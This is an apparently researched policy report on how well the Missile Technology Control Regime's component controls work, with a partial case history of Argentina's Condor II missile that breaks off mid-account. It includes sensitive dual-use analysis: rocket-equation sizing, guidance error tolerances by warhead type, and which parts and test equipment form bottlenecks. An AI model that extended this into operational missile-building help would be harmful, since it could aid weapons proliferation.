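# How well the Missile Technology Control Regime's controls on rocket parts have worked, and how they compare with controls on AI chips

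## What the Missile Technology Control Regime restricts

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is a voluntary understanding among 35 governments to restrict exports of long-range missiles and of the goods and technology for making them. Seven governments announced it in 1987. It covers complete rockets and drones, as well as a long list of parts, materials and machines, many of them dual-use (having both civilian and military uses). A component control is an export restriction on parts, materials or production equipment, rather than on finished weapons or published knowledge. Governments have nearly forty years of experience with component controls through the MTCR, and the United States now applies such controls to AI accelerators, the chips designed to train and run AI models.

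### The machine and its parts

A ballistic missile fires its engines for the first few minutes of flight, then coasts to its target on an arc. Most engines are either solid motors, which hold fuel and oxidiser together in one rubbery block, or liquid engines, which pump them from separate tanks into a combustion chamber. The structure around them (motor cases, tanks, the joints between stages) has to be strong and very light, because extra weight reduces the speed the missile can reach.

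A ballistic missile usually steers by inertial guidance. Gyroscopes and accelerometers on board track its motion without an outside signal, and a computer corrects its course until the engines stop. After that its path is mostly fixed, so a small error in speed or direction when the engines stop can make the missile miss by kilometres. A long-range missile also needs a re-entry body, a shell with a heat shield that keeps the warhead intact as it falls back through the atmosphere.

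A space launch vehicle, the rocket that puts a satellite into orbit, has the same stages, engines, tanks and guidance as a ballistic missile, but it needs no re-entry body because the satellite stays in orbit. Bowen (1997), in *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation*, calls the two technologies "virtually identical". How easily a country could turn one into the other is more disputed. US intelligence agencies, in an estimate from the mid-1990s that Bowen quotes, thought that converting a launcher into an intercontinental missile would be about as hard as building the missile from scratch. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, later criticized the estimate for presenting assumptions like this one as facts.

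### How the regime began

In the 1950s and 1960s the United States was fairly relaxed about the spread of rocket technology. It helped the space and research-rocket programmes of India, Brazil and Pakistan, as Tom Karako recounts in *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. It grew more concerned between 1978 and 1980, when South Korea, Taiwan and Libya tested missiles, Iraq tried to buy rocket stages from Italy, and India launched a satellite on its own rocket. According to Bowen, the five countries that worried American officials most were South Korea, Taiwan, Libya, India and Israel, all of which had nuclear programmes with a suspected military side.

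All five also depended on foreign suppliers. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency warned in its 1980 annual report that a buyer could acquire American missile technology "component by component", ostensibly for civilian purposes, through ordinary commercial licences. The United States and its allies had to address Soviet sales of whole Scud missiles to Arab clients through diplomacy, but they could restrict purchases in the West directly through export licensing.

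President Reagan responded with a directive, NSDD-70, on 30 November 1982. It made hindering the spread of missiles able to carry nuclear weapons American policy, put civilian rocket technology under equally strict control, and instructed officials to seek the cooperation of the other supplier countries. This supply-side policy aimed to make the missiles harder to obtain but did not address why a state might want them.

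Formal talks began in 1983 among the United States, Britain, France, West Germany and Italy, according to *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*, a reference page from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). Canada and Japan joined later, and the seven had an interim agreement by 1985. The main obstacle was disagreement over space launchers. Bowen reports that the United States needed about 18 months to persuade the others that controls on missiles would be worthless without controls on launchers, because controlling launchers meant restricting civilian goods and offending developing countries with space programmes. The seven announced the regime on 16 April 1987.

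At the press conference, an American official said the seven governments had restricted missiles rather than bombers because missiles offered more "speed and surprise". The official also said that comparable controls were not feasible for the aircraft trade, which was already decades old and worth tens of billions of dollars a year. So the governments chose missiles partly because they were dangerous and partly because a small group of industrial countries still held most of the supply.

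### Why 500 kilograms and 300 kilometres

The regime's strictest rules apply to rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kg over at least 300 km. Richard Speier, a Pentagon official who helped negotiate the regime, writes in an account reprinted by CSIS that a Defense Department working group settled on these numbers on 3 June 1983. A specialist at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory had estimated that the lightest nuclear warhead a new nuclear state was likely to build would weigh between 450 and 1,000 kg. The group based the range on the Korean peninsula, the most compact theatre in which it expected such missiles to appear, and judged that planners there would have little interest in missiles with a range under about 300 km.

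The group also set an accuracy figure. It wanted to control missiles that would land within 10 km of the target half the time, because a 20-kiloton bomb that landed farther away would do much less damage to a spread-out city. This is a very loose standard, since a state that wants to drop a nuclear weapon on a city does not need good guidance.

Other writers explain the range differently. Bowen says it referred mainly to distances in the Middle East, while *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime* (Alberque and Wright, 2021) derives it from the Scud's performance. Speier's account is the most detailed, and he was closest to the event. The Scud explanation also fits poorly with the Scud-B's usual range of 280 km, which is below the 300 km threshold. The missile still counts as over the threshold because its warhead weighs nearly a tonne and it would fly farther with a lighter one,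 a trade-off that governments are supposed to take into account under the rules.

Speier also describes the theory behind the controls. The working group proposed to ban exports of complete missiles, complete missile factories and possibly major subsystems. A country that wanted missiles would then have to build them from "smaller bits and pieces", which the group expected to be difficult.

### The two categories

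The regime's Guidelines set out how governments should decide on exports, and its Annex lists what they should control. The current list, MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024), is 82 pages long and divides the controlled items into two categories.

Category I covers complete rockets and drones above the threshold. It lists ballistic missiles, space launch vehicles and research rockets in a single entry. It also covers their main subsystems, including individual stages, re-entry vehicles, larger rocket motors and engines, guidance sets, systems that steer the exhaust, and the mechanisms that arm and fire a warhead. Motors are included if their total impulse is at least 1.1 million newton-seconds, equivalent to roughly eleven tonnes of thrust for ten seconds. Guidance sets are included if their error is 3.33 per cent of the range or less, which matches the working group's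 figure of 10 km over a range of 300 km.

MTCR's *Guidelines for transfer* set a "strong presumption to deny" any Category I export, whatever its purpose. A government may make an exception only rarely, after the buyer's government has given binding assurances, and the seller must then take responsibility for how the item is used. Factories for Category I items are the only thing members may not export at all. This ban covers only "specially designed" facilities, and the Annex defines equipment as specially designed only if it has no other function. A plant that could also make something else would therefore seem to fall outside the ban, and governments would judge its machines one by one under Category II.

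Category II covers everything else on the list, which includes smaller rockets that can still reach 300 km and hundreds of parts, chemicals, materials, machines and test rigs. Each government decides these exports case by case. The entries are very specific because they have to cover what missile builders need without restricting civilian businesses such as paint manufacturers.

| Category II item | Where the 2024 Annex draws the line | Use in a missile programme | An ordinary use |
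|---|---|---|---|
| Batch mixer | Works under vacuum, controls temperature, holds 110 litres or more, has an off-centre shaft | Blending solid propellant | Adhesives and sealants |
| Flow-forming machine | Takes computer control and coordinates more than two axes | Shaping seamless motor cases | Car wheels |
| Spherical aluminium powder | At least 97% aluminium, particles under 0.2 mm, a tenth of them under 0.063 mm | Fuel in solid propellant | Metal 3D printing |
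| Hydrazine | Concentration above 70% | Liquid fuel | Satellite thrusters |
| Radial ball bearing | Highest precision class, bore of 12 to 50 mm | Turbopumps in liquid engines | Machine-tool spindles |

Bowen explains that Category II was aimed at the states that Category I had kept from buying whole systems. Category II resembles a control on chips more than any other part of the regime does, and it leaves the most to each government's judgement.

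The list also covers know-how. Its definition of "technology" includes blueprints, manuals, training, consulting and "working knowledge", which comes close to what scholars call tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain by practice or from experienced colleagues and never fully write down. Teaching propellant casting abroad is therefore, at least on paper, an export that needs a licence. The controls do not apply to basic research or to anything in the public domain, such as a textbook on rocket propulsion.

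The members later extended these rules, which had covered only missiles for nuclear weapons, to missiles for chemical and biological weapons. Bowen and the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime* date this change to 1993. The MTCR website gives 1992, and the difference may be the time between the decision and its taking effect. Chemical and biological payloads can weigh far less than 500 kg, so weight alone could no longer identify the dangerous missiles. Governments now also apply a presumption of denial to missiles of any size if they judge that the buyer intends them for such weapons. In 2003 the members required one another to adopt "catch-all" controls, which let a government stop an unlisted item if it may be intended for such a missile.

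### No treaty, no inspectors

The regime is an "informal political understanding", according to its website, and its rules do not bind members under international law. It has no secretariat (the French foreign ministry distributes its papers) and no provisions for verification or compliance. Each government writes the rules into its own export law and applies them at its own discretion, and members discuss any doubts they have about one another.

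Members keep their export decisions consistent mainly through the "no-undercut" rule. If one member refuses an export and notifies the rest, the others should not make the sale themselves. CSIS describes this as an agreement to deny whatever a partner has denied, but the regime's own wording requires only that members consult before they consider exporting the item.

The regime also has no penalties for members that ignore its rules. The United States has its own law, which Congress passed to punish American and foreign firms that breach the guidelines, and NTI contrasts this with the quieter approach of the other members. The consequences that suppliers feared have therefore often been American. This makes the regime's own effect hard to judge, because a firm that backed out of a sale may have been responding to the US government and would have done so without the regime. Enforcement was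 patchy from the start. Within a year of the regime's announcement, it emerged that companies in several member states were supplying Argentina's Condor II missile.

### Members and current state

The regime has grown from seven members to 35. Argentina joined in 1993; Brazil, Russia and South Africa in 1995; South Korea in 2001; and India, the newest member, in 2016. Several of these countries had been targets of the regime before they joined. Members admit new ones by consensus, so each has a veto. Italy used its veto to delay India's admission because India had arrested two Italian servicemen.

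Russia is a member of the regime and chaired it in 2021–22. It has since bought missiles and drones from Iran and North Korea, which are not members. The Guidelines do not forbid these purchases, because they govern only what members sell.

China is not a member of the regime. It took no part in the original talks, and its sale to Saudi Arabia of missiles with a range of 2,700 km became public in 1988. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) reports that China agreed in 1992 to follow the guidelines. China's application to join has been under review for years. MTCR's *Membership* lists only Cyprus, Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia as formal adherents, so China decides for itself what its promise requires.

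The regime has been nearly inactive recently. The 2024 revision of the Annex changed only the entry on maraging steel, a very strong alloy. When the European Union updated its export list in November 2025, its *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) still cited that version. A new country normally becomes chair at each annual meeting, but in July 2026 the regime's home page, MTCR's *Our Mission*, still named Brazil, which had been chair since November 2023. This suggests that the members have not managed to agree on a successor.

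The most significant changes have come from the United States acting alone, mostly on drones. A large surveillance drone can carry 500 kg over 300 km, so it falls into Category I with ballistic missiles. From 2017 the United States asked its partners to relax this rule but could not get consensus. In July 2020 it announced that it would treat drones slower than 800 km an hour as Category II. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)* page, a memorandum that President Biden issued on 3 January 2025 gave officials more room to approve some Category I military exports case by case. It kept the presumption of denial and still excluded factories.

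On 15 September 2025 the State Department went further. It would now review drone exports "similar to how it reviews requests to export manned fighter aircraft", according to a fact sheet that the Congressional Research Service quotes. Reuters (2025) reported that this opened the way to selling Saudi Arabia more than 100 MQ-9 Reaper drones. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) repeats an unnamed official's commercial reason for the change, which was that the United States should be the leading supplier "instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China".

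The new policy does not appear to change the controls on rockets or their parts. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that looser rules for drones could make it respectable to loosen those for conventionally armed missiles too. Karako would welcome that, since he argues in his CSIS paper that the United States should now arm close allies with long-range missiles and drop the presumption of denial for them.

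### Four meanings of "effective"

Bowen wrote in 1997 that the regime had slowed missile proliferation "dramatically". Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs says the regime, of which Ireland is a member, has "significantly reduced" what proliferators can acquire. Alberque and Wright are more sceptical. They think the regime can delay a programme and make it more expensive, but that a state willing to pay for missiles will probably get them unless members add other pressures or rewards.

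Part of the disagreement is about what counts as working. A control can end a missile programme, delay it, raise its cost, or limit its quality, so that the state gets a missile with less range, accuracy or reliability than it wanted. A policy that ends no programmes might still delay one by ten years, which is valuable if the government that wanted the missile has fallen by then.

Each of these claims depends on an assumption about what would have happened to the programme without the controls, which simple counts can't show. Alberque and Wright note that three states had cruise missiles in 1987 and 23 had them by 2021. Without the regime, the 2021 number might have been 40, or it might still have been 23, so the increase doesn't prove that the regime failed.

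A missile programme that ended while the regime's controls were in place might have ended without them. Countries also abandon missile projects because of debt, a change of government or peace with the neighbour the missiles were aimed at, and these often coincide with foreign pressure. Alberque and Wright list the Condor II among the regime's successes but acknowledge that diplomacy and economic pressure helped.

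Estimating how long export controls delayed a missile requires comparing the date it flew with a realistic schedule for the same engineers with open access to suppliers. The date its makers promised is a poor baseline because rocket programmes run late everywhere, including in countries that can buy whatever they like. The estimate also has to allow for the possibility that engineers who were refused a part learned to make it, in which case controls that delayed their first missile may have sped up their third. Karako makes a related criticism about drones, arguing that American refusals to sell them encouraged Turkey, South Korea and Israel to build their own industries.

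To judge how the controls affected a missile's quality, we have to compare it with what the state would have built if it had been free to choose. A missile may be inaccurate because its makers could not buy a better guidance system, or equally because the government planned to arm it with a nuclear warhead and saw no reason to pay for more accuracy.

Higher cost seems the easiest effect of the controls to accept, since smugglers and front companies charge for their services and a home-built component usually costs more than one bought commercially. Estimating the increase requires knowing both what the programme spent and what the same parts would have cost on an open market, and governments seldom publish their missile programmes' accounts. A control can also raise costs without changing any decision, because even a large mark-up on a few components may be small compared with the total bill.

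## Engineering evidence: what a textbook gives and what it leaves out

The basic equation of rocket flight has been public since 1903, when Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published it. It gives the speed that a rocket gains by burning its propellant:

Δv = vₑ × ln(m₀ / m₁)

Here Δv is the gain in speed, vₑ is the speed of the exhaust as it leaves the engine, m₀ is the rocket's mass at launch and m₁ is its mass when the propellant has run out. Anyone can use this equation to estimate how big a missile has to be. The MTCR's founders expected that a state with such knowledge would make little progress toward a missile without the parts.

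### How big a missile has to be

Suppose a state wants a missile with a range of 1,000 km. On a flat Earth with no air, an object launched at 45 degrees travels a distance R = v²/g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s². A range of 1,000 km therefore requires a speed of about 3.1 km/s at burnout, when the engines stop. Gravity and air resistance slow the rocket as it climbs, so it needs perhaps another 0.7 km/s, or 3.8 km/s in all. If the exhaust leaves at 2.4 km/s, which is ordinary for simple propellants, the rocket must weigh e^(3.8/2.4), or about 4.9, times as much at launch as it does empty. About four-fifths of the launch weight is therefore propellant, and the remaining fifth must include the engine, tanks, guidance and warhead.

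The Soviet Scud-B shows how small the margin is. *Ballistic Missiles and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Fetter, 1991) lists it at 6 tonnes, with a one-tonne warhead and a range of 300 km. The same arithmetic gives a mass ratio of about 2.7 for that range, so about 2.2 tonnes would remain at burnout, made up of the one-tonne warhead and 1.2 tonnes of missile. A 6-tonne rocket going 1,000 km would have only 1.2 tonnes left at burnout, so a structure as heavy as the Scud's would leave no mass for a warhead.

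Iraq faced a milder form of this problem in the 1980s. It lengthened its Scuds to hold more propellant and made the warheads lighter, according to *Introduction to MCTL Part II*, a 1998 Pentagon survey of the technologies behind weapons of mass destruction. The modified missiles flew up to 600 km, but the warheads that reached Tel Aviv reportedly weighed 200 kg, according to Fetter.

The requirement rises steeply with range. An intercontinental missile needs a speed of about 7 km/s at burnout. With another 1 km/s allowed for losses, a single-stage rocket with the same exhaust speed must weigh 28 times its empty weight at launch, which leaves less than 4 per cent of the launch weight for everything except propellant. Designers avoid this by using several stages and dropping each one as it empties.

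All of this is in the textbooks, but the equation takes the exhaust speed and the empty weight as given. To reach those figures, a builder must make cases, tanks and nozzles that are light and don't fail. Commercial software helps with the design. The Pentagon's specialists ranked programs that predict airflow and structural stress as highly as hardware, because the programs reduce the number of engineers a state needs. The MTCR does not control general-purpose software that anyone can buy from a shop.

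### How accurate a missile has to be

A missile's range grows with the square of its speed, so a small error in speed at burnout moves the impact point by 2v/g times the error, where v is the burnout speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The 1,000 km missile is moving at 3,100 metres per second at burnout, so an error of 1 metre per second, or one part in 3,100, moves the impact point by about 640 metres.

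Imperfect instruments cause many of these errors. If an accelerometer's reading is off by one thousandth of g throughout a 60-second burn, the computer gets the speed wrong by 0.6 m/s and the missile lands about 380 metres from its target. A gyroscope that drifts by a degree an hour will be off by a sixtieth of a degree at the end of the burn, which can shift the impact sideways by up to 290 metres. A small error in the climb angle matters much less, because at 45 degrees the range barely changes with the angle.

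These estimates treat each error separately and ignore the atmosphere and the unevenness of the Earth's gravity. Arthur and Kemp (2025), in *Emerging Accuracy of Ballistic Missile Guidance Systems*, simulated whole trajectories that included both. They ran the simulation with many combinations of uncertain inputs to find how much each source of error adds to the miss.

The accuracy a missile needs depends on its warhead. The Pentagon group that set the MTCR's thresholds in 1983 thought a miss of up to 10 km was acceptable for a 20-kiloton bomb. The 1998 Pentagon survey put the figure at about 3 km. For conventional explosive, Fetter calculates from the attacks on wartime London that the one-tonne warhead of a German V-2 had a lethal area of about 1,500 square metres, a circle with a radius of about 22 metres. The table shows how large each error would have to be, on its own, to make the 1,000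 km missile miss by these distances.

| Warhead | Tolerable miss | Error in burnout speed | Constant accelerometer error over 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-kiloton nuclear, 1983 figure | 10 km | 16 m/s | 26 thousandths of g |
| 20-kiloton nuclear, 1998 figure | 3 km | 4.7 m/s | 8 thousandths of g |
| One tonne of high explosive | 22 m | 0.03 m/s | 0.06 thousandths of g |

A state that wants to hit a city with a nuclear weapon can use instruments more than a hundred times less accurate than it would need to hit a particular building with high explosive. Chemical warheads require accuracy somewhere in between. Fetter estimates that a chemical warhead could kill unprotected people over an area tens to hundreds of times larger than a conventional warhead could, so a miss of a few hundred metres would matter fairly little over a city.

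This makes it puzzling that the Pentagon's specialists called guidance the "principal impediment" for most countries trying to build their own missile, ranking it above making propellant and protecting the warhead from heat and vibration. The same survey describes accuracy as a minor consideration for nuclear attacks on cities.

The guidance and control system also keeps the missile from tumbling. In a missile without fins, the sensors, computer and steering have to detect and correct a disturbance within about a twentieth of a second. The fins on early missiles such as the Scud steady them in the air and allow much slower hardware, but add weight and drag. A state therefore needs working gyroscopes to fly a missile at all, though not especially good ones. The computer is less of an obstacle. In 1998 the specialists judged that an Intel 8086, a processor from 1978, could do the calculations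 in time.

Better guidance also improves accuracy only up to a point, because much of a ballistic missile's error arises during re-entry, when the warhead is falling through wind and uneven air and the guidance system no longer steers it.

### What makes the controlled parts hard to make

A missile's gyroscopes and accelerometers have to measure very small changes while the rocket shakes them and presses on them with several times the force of gravity. Makers need extremely fine machining and clean assembly rooms. They also have to calibrate each instrument so the computer can subtract its own small biases. When the regime began, few civilian products apart from aircraft and ships needed this quality, so governments had only a few suppliers to watch.

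A large solid motor has no pumps and few moving parts, but its propellant is hard to make. A crack or bubble exposes extra surface to the flame, the pressure jumps, and the motor may burst. The manufacturer has to blend tonnes of a thick, flammable mixture evenly, cast it without flaws, and inspect the inside without cutting it open. For this reason the MTCR Annex covers large mixers and powerful X-ray machines as well as motors. Building the first working motor seems to be the main hurdle, since the Pentagon's specialists thought almost everything in it would scale up to larger designs.

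The oxidiser, which supplies the oxygen, makes up most of a solid motor's weight. The chemistry is old, but the product has to be pure, with grains of the right size, and making it in bulk is dangerous. In May 1988 an explosion in Nevada destroyed one of only two American factories that made the main type. A small test motor needs little oxidiser, but a missile force needs a steady supply in tonnes, and orders of that size are easier to notice.

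Heat causes most of the trouble in nozzles. Exhaust at around 3,000°C wears away the throat of the nozzle, which lowers the thrust, and uneven wear can push the missile off course. Re-entry bodies have a similar problem that gets much worse with range. A warhead from an intercontinental missile re-enters at more than twice the speed of one from the 1,000 km missile, so each kilogram carries about five times the energy. Isby notes in *Barriers to Proliferation And Pathways to Transfer*, a 1998 working paper for a congressional commission on the missile threat, that the open literature already included details of heat shields good enough for intercontinental missiles. A state that has read this literature must still make the special carbon materials or find a seller.

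Test equipment is a less obvious bottleneck. Engineers cannot calibrate a gyroscope on a turntable less steady than the gyroscope itself. Vibration tables, thrust stands and wind tunnels let them find faults on the ground, while a programme without this equipment has to find faults in flight, using up a missile each time. Established powers flew many missiles. Karp (2000), in *The Spread of Ballistic Missiles and the Transformation of Global Security*, gives 30 to 40 test flights as the traditional Soviet and Russian number for a new intercontinental missile.

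A few successful tests prove very little about a missile's reliability. A missile that works only 55 per cent of the time still has a one in twenty chance of passing five tests in a row. Thirty straight successes would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a missile works at least about 90 per cent of the time. A state with only a handful of nuclear warheads can't make up for failures by firing more missiles, so it has good reason to care about reliability. Controls on good components and test equipment may therefore hurt such a state more by limiting its missiles' reliability than by limiting their accuracy.

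The Pentagon survey also rated countries on each technology, from 1 (limited) to 4 (more than sufficient), where 3 meant good enough for a basic weapon:

| Country, 1998 | Stretching a liquid-fuelled missile's airframe | Solid motors | Liquid engines | Inertial measurement units | Separating warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| India | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| North Korea | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
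| Iraq | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Pakistan | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Iran | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Libya | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Iraq, Pakistan and Iran could all handle airframes and liquid engines but lagged badly on inertial instruments, which fits the claim that guidance was the bottleneck. However, the ratings measured what a country could make or legally import. Iraq was under United Nations sanctions in 1998, so its low score for guidance partly reflects the controls. We can't tell from the table whether gyroscopes are harder to make than rocket engines or only harder to buy.

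The survey's cost estimates suggest how much a state could save by continuing to buy parts abroad. A missile factory from North Korea or China would cost about $200 million if the buyer got critical parts such as guidance systems elsewhere, while complete independence would cost about $1 billion. These are round numbers from a single source, but the difference of about $800 million is large compared with the survey's price for a single missile, which is as little as $1.5 million.

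### Skill that people carry with them

Even a state with all the right parts may not be able to make them work together, because much of the skill involved is tacit knowledge. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie has made the most influential argument that this slows the spread of weapons. His *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance based on about 140 interviews, traces how missiles became so accurate and considers in what sense a technology could be "uninvented". A chapter he wrote with Graham Spinardi in *Knowing Machines* (1996) develops the argument further, but its evidence concerns nuclear bombs.

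Their best example is the Los Alamos laboratory, which built the first atomic bombs. By 1943 the physicists thought they had the essential idea. One of them, Eugene Wigner, told a colleague that once they had the nuclear material the rest would be easy. The first plan called for 18 scientists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, because a long series of supposedly practical details had turned out to be hard.

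The Soviet and British programmes both began by trying to copy an American design, but MacKenzie and Spinardi find that both ended up reinventing much of it. They also interviewed nearly 50 current and former weapons laboratory staff, who described work that depended heavily on judgement. Such skills decay without practice, and relearning them may take a group as long as it took the pioneers to learn them. If missile-building is similar, a supplier that refuses to send experienced engineers is withholding knowledge that a buyer can't get from books.

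MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge three limits to their argument: later builders know from earlier programmes how hard the task is, neighbouring industries can supply some of the skills, and a cruder design may be good enough. All three weaken the argument more for missiles than for bombs. Many more countries have built missiles, the neighbouring industries include aircraft, artillery rockets and space launch, and the Scud, a crude design, has been very successful.

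Engineers can also take their knowledge abroad. Isby wrote in 1998 that missile know-how was "out there", on the shelves of American university libraries and in the heads of unemployed Soviet engineers. The Pentagon's specialists expected that as many as two million physicists and engineers might become available as Russia and Western Europe cut their defence industries. They also listed six countries whose missile programmes had reportedly had help from German firms. Governments went to some trouble to hire experienced people, which supports MacKenzie's view that they matter. Controls on parts do little to stop this spread of expertise unless governments also restrict training and consulting. The MTCR's definition of technology covers both, but licensing officers can inspect a shipment of parts much more easily than they can monitor what engineers tell their clients.

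### The Scud barrier

Building a Scud-type missile avoids most of these bottlenecks. Its liquid engine needs no large mixer or flawless block of propellant. It has fins, so its controls can be slow. It flies only a few hundred kilometres, so it comes back slowly enough for fairly simple heat protection. A satellite launcher may need something as demanding as the cryogenic engine that India struggled to obtain, which burns extremely cold liquid hydrogen, but a Scud does not.

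A 1991 study for the CIA, which Isby cites, estimated that a developing country could produce a short-range missile in ten years, or in six with foreign participation. Iraq apparently learned to produce Scuds in five years. General Bernard Schriever, who ran the first American intercontinental missile programme, called even intercontinental missiles an "engineering exercise, not a research problem" for a newcomer, since others had already found the solution.

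Karp writes in *Stemming the Spread of Missiles*, an article for the regime's 25th anniversary, that negotiators gave up on stopping the spread of Soviet Scuds before they announced the MTCR, because about a dozen countries already had them. Scud technology then became the regime's most difficult problem.

But the Scud is a poor starting point for a long-range missile. Isby calls the gap between 1950s technology and an intercontinental missile the "Scud barrier", and the rocket equation shows why it exists. A rocket can have a heavy structure and a modest exhaust speed if it has to weigh only 2.7 times its empty weight when fueled, but not if it has to weigh 28 times its empty weight. Iraq tried to increase the range by strapping five Scuds together, which in theory gave 2,200 km.

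A state can also make up for less advanced technology by building a larger missile. The Chinese missile that Saudi Arabia bought in the 1980s weighs 68 tonnes, by Fetter's figures, and flies less than 3,500 km with a one-tonne warhead. The American Minuteman III weighs 35 tonnes and has intercontinental range. Better materials, propellant and staging make the Minuteman lighter and so much easier to hide and protect. Controls on components may therefore make a missile more vulnerable even when they don't stop a state from building it.

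These barriers also weaken over time. Karp argues that long-range missiles become simpler and cheaper to develop as electronics, components and manufacturing improve, so limiting their spread depends more on political restraint. In 2000 he thought that some emerging programmes were becoming so self-sufficient that foreign controls could no longer stop them. By 2012 he was less sure about Iran, which still seemed to be importing heat-resistant exhaust vanes in 2010. The Israeli missile expert Uzi Rubin, by contrast, thought Iran's industry was already too advanced for export controls to stop it.

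Both may be right, because a country that no longer needs foreign parts to continue its missile programme may still want them to speed it up or to build a better missile. Each passing year mainly makes old designs, such as the Scud of 1962, easier to copy, but a state whose neighbours now have missile defences may want something better.

### Which parts were worth controlling, in 1991 and now

In the 1991 study *Assessing Ballistic Missile Proliferation and Its Control*, researchers at Stanford University's CISAC tried to identify the key technologies and systems "whose control is essential". The study covered sixteen states that had ballistic missiles or might soon have them. It also compared missiles with strike aircraft and considered controls on both, since a state that can't get a missile may be able to use a plane instead.

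According to Isby, the study placed India, Israel and possibly Taiwan in an advanced group that could build intercontinental missiles with 1960s technology. For those countries, controls on 1960s-level parts came too late to matter much. The controls could do more against states such as Libya, which lacked most of the technologies needed to build a missile.

A part is most worth controlling when missile builders can't do without it and few firms sell it. Inertial instruments fit that description well in the 1980s but fit it less well now. Laser gyroscopes, which have no spinning wheel, replaced mechanical ones in airliners, as MacKenzie recounts in another chapter of *Knowing Machines*. Isby reported in 1998 that new low-cost inertial guidance was widely available from the United States. Phones and hobby drones now contain tiny silicon gyroscopes and accelerometers. These are far worse than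 the instruments in an American missile, but the table of tolerable errors shows that a nuclear-armed state doesn't need instruments that good. Cheap sensors have therefore weakened guidance controls most for nuclear missiles, whose spread the regime was originally meant to prevent.

Satellite navigation weakens the controls where accuracy matters, because a satellite fix can correct small errors in the speed and position given by the inertial instruments. If it reduced the error in burnout speed to 0.1 m/s, the part of the miss caused by that error would shrink to about 64 metres. Satellite navigation also lets the crew of a mobile launcher find their position and direction quickly, without going to a pre-surveyed site. It cannot replace gyroscopes altogether. The Pentagon's specialists calculated that two excellent GPS receivers ten metres apart on a missile would measure its tilt to about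 a hundredth of a radian, but stable flight requires about a thousandth.

Satellite navigation doesn't remove the errors a ballistic missile picks up during re-entry, so cheap navigation has probably done more for cruise missiles, which can steer all the way to the target. Fetter predicted this in 1991. The American sea-launched cruise missile navigated by sophisticated radar and image-matching and cost about $1.5 million. He estimated that a simple missile with a satellite receiver and the same range and payload could cost less than $250,000.

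The United States at first tried to protect itself by deliberately making the civilian GPS signal less accurate. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GPS in Peace and War* reported the RAND Corporation's warning that this protection was eroding, because ground stations and other add-on systems could broadcast corrections. Washington stopped degrading the signal in 2000. The remaining control, in the MTCR Annex, covers airborne receivers that work at more than 600 m/s, which is less than a fifth of the example missile's speed at burnout. In practice that limit is often a software setting on a cheap chip, and it is much harder to police than a trade in precision gyroscopes.

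### What a state can actually obtain

Engineering analysis can identify which parts a missile needs, but it is much worse at predicting who will get them. In 1998 the Pentagon's specialists rated Brazil, Canada, Egypt and Sweden as having sufficient technology for an intercontinental missile, and put North Korea a grade lower. None of the first four has built one, but North Korea tested one in 2017. An earlier panel, whose list Isby reproduces, had named Brazil, India, Italy, Israel, Japan, Germany and Sweden as the only countries that could build one within ten years.

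These experts may have been right about the factories. They rated what each country's industry could do, but the outcome also depended on how badly its government wanted the missile, who was willing to help and what it could buy secretly. Availability also depends on quantity. A buyer might get enough good gyroscopes for test flights through a front company but never find enough for fifty missiles. A programme can have money, designs and foreign engineers and still get stuck on a single system, as Argentina's Condor II did with its guidance.

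## Argentina's Condor II: a case history

The Condor II was a two-stage ballistic missile that Argentina developed in the 1980s with money from Iraq and engineers from Western Europe. The MTCR's members agreed to make blocking it a priority at their first policy meeting, in Rome in September 1988. Argentina cancelled the missile in 1991, and American officials have since cited the cancellation as the regime's clearest success.

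### From research rocket to missile

Argentina had launched solid-fuelled research rockets since the 1960s, some of them with NASA. Its generals became interested in missiles after they took power in 1976, when foreign governments grew reluctant to sell them arms. In 1978 they almost went to war with Chile. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Argentina Missile Chronology* (2010), the head of the Air Force signed a secret "Satellite Development Plan" on 10 August 1979, which became the plan for the Condor.

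For *El origen del misil Cóndor II (1976-1983)*, Blinder (2015) interviewed several retired officers and an engineer who worked on the programme. A retired brigadier who had led the early work recalled telling the Air Force staff in 1979 that Argentina could not build a military rocket with the people and equipment it had. He told them it would need ten years and would have to buy foreign technology with the know-how included. In 1980 he visited France, West Germany, Italy and Israel. He thought the French propellant was obsolete and could not agree a budget with the Israelis, so he made a deal with the Germans and Italians, to whom he presented the project as peaceful.

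The German partner was Messerschmitt-Bölkow-Blohm (MBB), an aerospace company partly owned by the state. The Italian partner was SNIA-BPD, a rocket maker owned by Fiat. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Argentina Missile Overview* dates the first contract to 1979 and says Argentina hired MBB through Consen, a group of companies run from Zug in Switzerland. Consen was formally independent, but it used MBB's offices and hired more than ten of MBB's senior missile experts. The contract was for the Condor I, a single-stage rocket meant to carry 400 kg over 150 km.

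Between 1979 and 1981 a small secret commission also studied whether the Air Force could build a nuclear warhead for a medium-range missile. It concluded that the Air Force could not get highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and work continued on conventional warheads.

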